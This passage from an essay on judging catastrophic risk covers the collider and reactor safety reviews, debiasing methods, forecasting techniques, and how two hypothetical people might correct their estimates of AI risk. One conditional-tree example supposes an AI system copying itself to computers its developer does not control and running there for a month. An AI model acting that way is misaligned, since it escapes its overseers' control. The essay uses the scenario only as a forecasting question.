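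The study did better at identifying what could go wrong. Regulators had worried most about a large pipe suddenly breaking, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. A list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe might likewise be useful, even if nobody should trust the probability estimated from it.

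### Black holes and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions would create a black hole, or would shift empty space into a more stable state, a change that would destroy the universe. Others feared "strangelets", hypothetical specks of an unusual kind of matter that might convert everything they touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into the same matter.

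The laboratory asked a group of physicists to look into this. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics ruled out all three scenarios. For instance, a dangerous strangelet would have to be stable and negatively charged, and they thought each very unlikely.

They also had evidence from nature, because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has destroyed empty space. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. Dividing the second number by the first puts the chance that RHIC would destroy the universe in this way below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

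For strangelets, the physicists relied partly on the survival of the Moon, and the original version of their report misjudged that evidence. Under some assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, which they called a "comfortable margin of error". Kent suggests how such able physicists could have written that. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. Its survival is therefore good evidence against near-certain disaster, which can look very reassuring. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is hardly any evidence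 against a risk of that size.

Another team had put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years. Kent multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The physicist Alvaro de Rújula, a member of that team, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that these figures were upper limits and that the true risk might be zero.

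After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and his colleagues removed their reassuring remarks about the limits and based their case on the theory. Kent complains that this came too late, because the government had already approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003.

### Who was checking

Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to take part in judging its safety, and to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand. The legal scholar Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), describes how particle physics fell far short of this. In 1993 Congress cancelled a giant collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. Those who stayed in the field concluded that they had to stick together. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, set up a group in 2007 to review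 the safety of its new Large Hadron Collider, all five members were physicists from CERN's theory division.

Johnson also describes how the argument about black holes kept changing. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that a collider powerful enough to make one was "a pipe dream". Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has extra hidden dimensions, the Large Hadron Collider might make a black hole every second. A CERN panel answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once. Then in 2004 William Unruh, one of the physicists whose work supported the theory of evaporation, co-wrote a paper calling it "an open question". By 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had a new argument, based on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap stable black holes. If cosmic rays or colliders could make stable black holes that would consume the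 Earth quickly, these stars would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers can see that they still exist.

The conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. You would expect this if people were trying to justify a decision they had already made, but also if they had good general reasons to think colliders were safe and gradually found better ways to show it. The 2008 argument is better because it still works if black holes don't evaporate. But someone who read only the 1999 report would not have known how weak the earlier argument was.

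RHIC finished its last run in February 2026, after 25 years and more than 300 trillion collisions, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026). The Earth's survival rules out a quick disaster, but not every slow one. Giddings and Mangano calculated that in a universe with one extra dimension, a stable black hole could consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years. The white dwarfs are better evidence against a disaster that slow.

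Critics make mistakes as well. Kent's 2003 paper about other people's errors overstated one of its risk limits by a factor of two. He corrected the limit in 2015, having found the error only because Johnson asked him about the figure.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure assumes the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, a reader has to include the possibility that the argument is wrong.

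Call the catastrophe *X*, and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. Either *A* is true or it isn't, so there are two ways for *X* to happen:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one of them times the chance of the other given the first. P(*X*|*A*) stands for the chance of *X* given *A*, so:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

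Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so lowering the report's figure further would have almost no effect on the total.

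The chance that the safety argument was flawed was probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the top journals' papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. They still got a risk below one in a trillion per year after fixing the gap, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

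The risk of disaster if a safety argument is flawed therefore matters a great deal, and it is usually the hardest number to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that it was. A physicist could reply that the risk is far lower than that because the collider mostly repeats what cosmic rays already do. That may well be right, but this argument could also be flawed.

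Extremely small figures, like Beth's 10⁻⁵⁰, therefore can't be accepted as stated. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure may be fair if the physics is right, but it isn't a fair overall estimate, because the physics could be wrong.

A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the overall risk drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. But Kent points out that the evidence from cosmic rays depends on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments, so the same mistake could undermine both.

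Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though the chance of being wrong that it is harmless never falls to zero. Nobody knows of any way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a reader should believe the original estimate of one in a billion, the overall estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

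### Applying it to a high estimate

The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose a detailed model of how AI will develop gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. Ingrid thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is roughly right, and would put the risk at 5% if it isn't:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.025 = 42.5%

Sempere recommends a similar split to forecasters, and suspects that some of the most alarmed people don't make it.

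Ingrid's answer depends mostly on how far she trusts the AI model. She would get 65% if she trusted it 80%, and 20% if she trusted it 20%, so it takes a large change in trust to move her figure far. But with the one-in-a-billion report, if the chance that the argument is sound falls from just 99.9% to 99.8%, the chance of a flaw doubles, and the overall risk rises from about one in a million to about two in a million. If Ingrid's trust in the model fell by the same tenth of a percentage point, her 42.5% would drop by less than 0.1 points.

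Neither correction justifies simply settling on a figure in between. The 5% is also a judgement, and if Ingrid gets it from friends persuaded by the same model, she has barely allowed for the model being wrong.

### What the survivors can't tell

Paul might conclude from these cases that frightening predictions about new technology usually come to nothing, while Ingrid might conclude from Castle Bravo and Three Mile Island that experts are too confident. With so few cases, either of them could easily find support by choosing which ones to mention. People also remember cases partly because of how they ended, since a danger that experts dismissed and that never appeared leaves nothing to write about.

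Only the bomb and the colliders threatened to kill everyone. If each had carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had an 81% chance of surviving both. People can only look back on dangers that humanity survived, so the record would look the same whether the risks were very small or humanity was very lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the argument that RHIC was safe.

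Smaller accidents don't have this problem, because people survive to record them. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a method for estimating the risk of a catastrophe also predicts how often lesser accidents should happen, those predictions can be checked against the record. The Bravo designers' error and the *Reactor Safety Study*'s narrow margins are evidence of how far off experts' calculations can be, even though neither accident came close to ending humanity.

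The lessons are harder to apply to AI. The physicists had well-tested laws and could look at the Moon and the stars to see how natural versions of their experiments had turned out. Nobody has anything like that for AI systems more capable than people, so much more of the question remains trans-scientific in Weinberg's sense. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that this difference is only a matter of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the shuttle had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

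## Methods for correcting one's own estimate

Business schools teach the decision to launch *Challenger* as an exercise, and psychologists have used a disguised version of it to test whether people can learn to correct their own judgement. Such tests need a right answer to check people's answers against, and nobody has one for AI risk. Ingrid and Paul therefore have to ask what each method changes and whether that change would carry over to AI risk.

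Some methods change which reasons a person considers before she settles on an estimate, and some train her in advance. Others combine several people's estimates or adjust an estimate after she has made it.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

The easiest method is to think of reasons why you might be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on this method, with 150 people in all. In one, people with firm views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more. The other experiment, in which people tested an impression of somebody's personality, had the same result.

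Lord and colleagues asked the second group to imagine the opposite result and see whether their objections still applied. An instruction to be fair is little help to someone who already thinks she is fair, but she can still carry out this check.

Considering the opposite also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price that was too high or too low. The experts' valuations moved towards that price, but less so if they first listed arguments against it. In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite add together, so considering the opposite offsets the anchor's influence without removing it.

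People can overdo this. In experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and his colleagues, people who had to think of many ways an event could have turned out differently became more inclined to see the actual outcome as inevitable. They found the task hard and apparently concluded that there weren't many alternatives. If Paul tries to list ten reasons to worry about AI and gets stuck at four, he might likewise decide that the case is weak, even though four could be enough.

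Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, recommends a related exercise called a premortem. Before a group commits to a plan, everyone imagines that it has failed and writes down why. Klein and two colleagues tried this on 178 people who were assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than asking them for criticisms or for pros and cons did. That is useful if they had been overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether they had been, because nobody put the plan into effect.

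Ingrid could imagine that it is 2060, AI has gone well and her 20% looks silly. Paul could imagine a catastrophe and explain what he missed. Some people have done something similar, as Grace did with her list of gaps, but no trial has shown that this exercise makes estimates of AI risk more accurate, and none could do so soon. A trial could at least test whether it brings alarmed and calm people closer together.

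### Practice with the answers

Calibration practice consists of answering many questions, stating how sure you are of each answer, and looking up the results. If Ingrid is right on only 75 of the 100 answers she was 90% sure of, she learns that when she feels 90% sure, she should be about 75% sure. Feedback matters because people otherwise tend to remember the times they were right, as a researcher told the University of Queensland (2025).

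In the tournaments that identified the superforecasters, the organisers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour's training in probability and forecasting. Over four years of short-range questions, the trained volunteers' error scores were 6 to 11% lower than those of untrained volunteers.

Good calibration in one area doesn't transfer well to others. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, cite older findings that weather forecasters are well calibrated about the chance of rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Very small probabilities are also hard to check. For estimates like his 0.2%, Paul would need about 500 comparable questions before he could expect even one of the events to happen.

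### A detective game and a racing team

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could reduce particular biases for months. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game lasting about an hour, and 243 completed the session. Players of the game look for a missing neighbour and have to make judgements based on little evidence. After each level, they get an explanation of the biases involved, a score for their own biases and practice questions.

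The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), and the video reduced it by 0.38. Two months later the reductions were 0.58 and 0.26. The game also reduced forms of the bias that it hadn't covered. But everyone received some training, so part of the gain may have come from taking a similar test again.

The video was better at teaching people to *recognise* the biases. Its viewers' scores on a 100-point test rose from about 35 to 69, while the players' rose only to 59. But the players' own judgement improved more. If this holds generally, Ingrid and Paul shouldn't expect much protection from having read about confirmation bias.

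Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 2019) used the *Challenger* exercise to test the game on business students in Paris. Each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The prize money favoured racing. The engine was almost certain to fail at that temperature, but a student could see this only by comparing two graphs with different scales, one of races with failures and one of races without. The students didn't know that the exercise was connected to the game.

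Among the 290 students, 72.2% of those who hadn't yet played the game chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. That is a relative fall of about 19%, though the paper's abstract gives 29%. The students had picked their own training sessions, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. However, there was less scope for such differences among the 50 students who played within a day before or after the exercise, and their gap was larger, with 85.7% of those who hadn't yet played choosing to race, compared with 50% of those who had.

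The trained students gave fewer reasons for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more reasons against it. They seem to have put less effort into making the case for what they wanted to do.

Trained students chose the better option more often, but that option was always to withdraw, so training that simply made people timid would have produced the same result. The finding therefore doesn't answer the worry that such training makes people overcorrect, though PsyPost took it that way. Sellier and colleagues found that the trained students' lower confidence didn't explain their choices, but this doesn't rule out timidity, because a person can be both cautious and confident. A stronger test would add a version of the case in which the engine is safe and the students ought to race. Without one, Paul could fairly say that the experiment is no evidence about whether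 the training would make people too worried about AI.

That result also has little support from other studies. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found twelve, only one of which tested a realistic setting, and judged the evidence insufficient to say that training substantially helps people with real decisions. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, pooled 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found that training modestly reduced bias among students.

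### Delphi rounds and weighted experts

Groups can correct errors that only one member makes. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, often with reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague and to change one's mind without embarrassment.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the trials of Delphi groups. The groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. But many of these trials asked students about facts from an almanac, so they provide little evidence about long-range forecasts by specialists.

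Seeing one another's answers can also bring people's estimates closer together without making their average more accurate, as happened in an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues cited in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. A Delphi organiser can limit this problem by keeping the first-round answers, which are the closest thing available to independent first impressions.

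The 2022 extinction tournament, which was a Delphi study in most respects, applied the method to AI risk. It did not produce agreement or show who was right.

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how much they know. Each expert answers the question of interest and some "seed" questions whose answers the organisers already have. For every quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

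If an expert gives ten ranges with 90% confidence and only five contain the truth, she gets little or no weight, because ranges that deserved that confidence would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. Cooke's actual score also counts how often the truth falls above or below the middle estimate. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight, since a range like "between 1 and 1,000" is likely to contain the truth but is not very helpful.

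In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies done for clients such as government agencies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that combined accuracy with precision. The advantage came from the performance-weighted forecasts' much narrower ranges. On average, they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted forecasts.

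Nobody seems to have applied Cooke's weights to estimates of AI catastrophe risk. Seed questions could cover benchmark scores and company revenues, but in the tournament, accuracy on questions like these had practically no link to views on long-term risk. The weights would therefore probably favour neither side.

### Conditional trees

A forecaster can also connect the distant question to nearer ones. In a conditional tree, she picks an event that may happen by some date, then estimates the probability of the catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. She can add later events under each branch.

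Here is a small one. The question is whether, by the end of 2030, outside investigators will confirm that an AI system copied itself to computers its developer didn't control and kept running there for a month. Ingrid gives this a 30% chance, and says her estimate of AI risk would then be 40%. Her current estimate of 20% fixes the other branch:

20% = 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × *x*, so *x* ≈ 11.4%

Paul gives the event a 5% chance and would go to 2% if it happened, which leaves him at about 0.1% if it doesn't.

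| | Ingrid | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens by 2030 | 30% | 5% |
| AI risk if it does | 40% | 2% |
| AI risk if it doesn't | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| AI risk today | 20% | 0.2% |

If the event happens, Ingrid's estimate will be 20 times Paul's instead of 100 times. If it doesn't, the two will be slightly further apart than they are now. An onlooker can also use the result to compare their pictures of AI. Ingrid thought the event six times as likely as Paul did, so its happening would favour her picture by a factor of 6, and its not happening would favour Paul's by 95/70, or about 1.4.

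The Forecasting Research Institute has built such trees with AI experts. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), it reported that the resulting questions were more informative about AI risk than questions from an existing forecasting site, meaning that forecasters said the answers would change their estimates more. Forecasters may not actually change their estimates as much as they said. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, even the best questions were expected to close little of the gap between the two sides.

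Writing the tree down makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result later. But it can't test the last step, from the final observable event to the catastrophe. If the event happens and Paul moves his estimate to 2%, he has kept his word, but nobody will know whether 2% was the right estimate.

### What it takes to correct a bias

None of these methods deals with the influences that have already shaped Ingrid's 20%. She could try to estimate their effect and undo it. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that this works only if a person is aware of the bias, wants to correct it, knows its direction and size, and has enough control over her thinking to make the correction.

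Ingrid knows about her book and wants to be right, so she meets the first two conditions, but control is harder. *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias* (Marks and Arkes, 2010) describes eight experiments in which people tried to disregard something they had learned. Their success depended on whether they could still tell where their knowledge had come from. After so many years, Ingrid can't say which of her ideas came from the book, which from colleagues, and which from her own work.

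The worst problem is estimating the size of the bias. Econlib (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of studies in which researchers warned people about a bias. Some people corrected it completely, some too little, some too much, and some not at all. The blogger adds that an economist might see a mixture of over- and undercorrection as a sign of rationality, presumably because the errors could cancel across a crowd. That doesn't help Ingrid, who is one person and can't tell whether she is correcting too much or too little.

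Overcorrection appears in experiments on priming, where a recently encountered word or idea affects people's next judgement. For example, somebody who has just been thinking about kindness tends to rate a stranger as kinder. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) reminded half of their participants of the earlier task. Judgements moved towards the primed idea among participants who got no reminder, but away from it among those who did. Strack and colleagues attributed this to people correcting for an influence they had noticed. A reminded participant would rate the stranger as less kind than if they had never thought about kindness.

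In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty and Wegener (1993) questioned the assumption that corrections always run in that direction. They argued that people adjust in whichever direction their own theory of the bias suggests. So if Ingrid is wrong about how the book affected her, correcting for it will make her estimate worse, however sincerely she does it.

A little arithmetic shows how large a correction she can risk. Suppose the book multiplied her odds by some factor *b*, and she divides them by *d*. If *d* equals *b*, she is exactly right. If *d* is larger, she ends up too low by a factor of *d*/*b*, when she had been too high by a factor of *b*. The correction therefore leaves her closer to a fair reading only if *d*/*b* is smaller than *b*:

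*d* < *b*²

Dividing by 3 helps only if the book had multiplied her odds by more than about 1.7, the square root of 3. If the book had multiplied them by only 1.2, dividing by 3 replaces a small overestimate with a much larger underestimate. Dividing by 1.5 is safer because it helps whenever the real factor is above about 1.2.

### Two people and one procedure

Leila is a nurse who has read essays about AI every week for three years. Nearly all of them were alarmed, and she puts AI risk at 40%. Victor works for an AI company, where most of what he hears about the danger comes from people who think it exaggerated. He puts it at 1%. Suppose both of them go through the same steps:

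1. Write down the current estimate as odds.
2. Decide which way the error probably runs, using facts that somebody else could check, such as a list of what they read last year.
3. Choose a smallest and a largest plausible factor for the error, before working out where either would lead.
4. Divide or multiply the odds, and report the whole range.

Leila starts with odds of 2 to 3 and divides them, because her reading list pushes her estimate up. Victor starts with odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies them, because what he hears pushes his estimate down. Both choose factors from 1.5 to 3.

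| | Start | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila (dividing the odds) | 40% | 31% | 18% |
| Victor (multiplying the odds) | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |

These factors are only illustrations. Nobody has measured how far three years of alarmed essays, or a job at an AI company, shift a person's odds. If a decent argument has a Bayes factor of about 1.5, then correcting by a factor of 1.5 offsets one extra argument on one side, and correcting by a factor of 3 offsets nearly three. Those corrections seem plausible for somebody who reads a lot, but so do others. Herd's guesses for all biases combined run from 1.39, for a very careful person, to 44.70, for a motivated person in an echo chamber. Correcting by 44.70 would lower Leila's estimate to 1.5% and raise Victor's to 31%, roughly swapping their estimates.

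Step 2 can go wrong too. If Leila discounted the essays as she read them because she knew they were one-sided, she would now be correcting for the same thing twice. Victor's colleagues may play down the danger while exaggerating what their systems will soon be able to do, and these could push his estimate in opposite directions.

They could replace some of the guesswork with reading. Victor might choose the three best reassuring pieces he knows for Leila, and she might choose three alarmed ones for him. If her estimate fell from 40% to 33%, her odds would have fallen by a factor of about 1.35, and she would know which arguments had done it. She shouldn't then also divide her odds by 1.5 to correct for the same missing arguments. Reading might also show her that the reassuring arguments are poor, which dividing can't do, and she could then reasonably stay near 40%. Reading can't correct for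 arguments that nobody has written.

### Whether to act differently

Leila is wondering whether to stop paying into her pension. If the chance of a catastrophe is 40%, and a catastrophe would certainly make the money useless, there is still a 60% chance that she will need it. If the chance of a catastrophe is 18%, that rises to 82%. She should probably keep saving in both cases, so the correction makes no difference to this decision.

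She has also thought about giving up nursing to work on AI safety. If her work would cut the risk by a fixed proportion, it would be a bit more than twice as valuable at a risk of 40% as at 18%. That could change a close decision, but she knows far less about how good she would be at the work. Her guess about that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so she would learn more from a trial project than from another month of adjusting her risk estimate.

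Victor's case looks different because his number is small. Suppose his company is considering a precaution that would reduce AI risk by a hundredth of its current size, and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. At his uncorrected 1%, the precaution saves 800,000 lives on average:

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

At 3%, the precaution saves 2.4 million. If it works and causes a few weeks' delay, he should support it at any of his estimates. He could reach that conclusion by taking his own 1% seriously, without distrusting himself.

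The calculation leaves out a lot. The precaution may do nothing, or a delay may keep a useful medicine from people who need it. Victor's 1% is also the risk from all advanced AI, and his company's next product may contribute only a tiny part of it. For some decisions, then, the benefits and drawbacks will be close, and it will matter whether his estimate is 1% or 3%. If he would refuse to work on a project when his estimate is above 2%, his decision depends on a factor he picked without evidence. He would do better to find out more about the project than to debate whether the factor should be 1.5 or 3.

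### Distrust as a way out

People can use self-distrust to avoid conclusions they don't like. Victor reads a strong paper about deceptive AI systems, feels uneasy, and tells himself that he has never been good at judging such arguments. The following week he reads a reassuring paper and doesn't doubt his ability to judge it.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends something like Victor's first reaction. He describes reading cranks' theories of ancient history along with their critics' rebuttals. Each side convinced him until he read the other. He decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad in fields like this, and that he would do better to stay with the accepted view even when an argument against it seemed convincing. He thinks most people are right to do the same, but he is glad that some don't, because somebody has to notice when the accepted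 view is wrong.

Staying with the accepted view when one can't judge the arguments is good advice about Bronze Age chronology, where there is an accepted view. On AI risk, Victor would have to say which view he is staying with. If he can't judge the arguments, he can't judge that the alarmed ones are weak, so his 1% loses its support too. He might fall back on the surveyed AI researchers' median of 10%, despite its faults, and Leila could do the same, dropping from 40%. Victor can keep his 1% only if he applies the advice to the alarmed arguments but not to the reassuring ones.

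Leila has the same temptation. Her dread keeps her awake, and "I've been reading too much of this stuff" would be comforting to believe and is probably true. Choosing her factor before she does the division gives her some protection, but agreeing with Victor on one factor for both of them would be better. Victor would like a large factor for Leila and a small one for himself, and she would like the reverse. If they settled on 2, her estimate would become 25% and his would become 2%. Their real factors may differ, but neither could choose a factor to get the answer they wanted.

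### Why not knowing isn't a reason to ignore it

Distrusting estimates of AI risk is not a reason to live as if the risk were zero, because zero is also an estimate, and a much more confident one than Leila's or Victor's. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should act on the average, which is about 5%, so she has more reason to worry than somebody who knows that the risk is 0.1%.

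The same calculation can also overstate the risk, because anyone can put a frightening number into it. If she gives the 10% figure half the weight only because a friend mentioned it, she has little reason to trust her 5%. Precautions also have drawbacks, and some could make matters worse, so uncertainty doesn't justify every measure proposed against AI.

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* warns that readers who are already modest may become underconfident after reading it. Herd suggests, as speculation, giving ranges instead of single figures and continuing to work on the biases, since effort can reduce them. Ranges, such as "18 to 40%" for Leila and "1 to 3%" for Victor, at least discourage false precision and let other people see which decisions depend on the exact number.

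Their ranges don't overlap, but they could still agree on a lot. The biologists at Asilomar chose their precautions without agreeing on a probability, partly because they could relax the rules later. Leila and Victor might both support outside testing of new models and public reports of incidents, since these are a small burden compared with a catastrophe and would give them both better evidence than their reading does.
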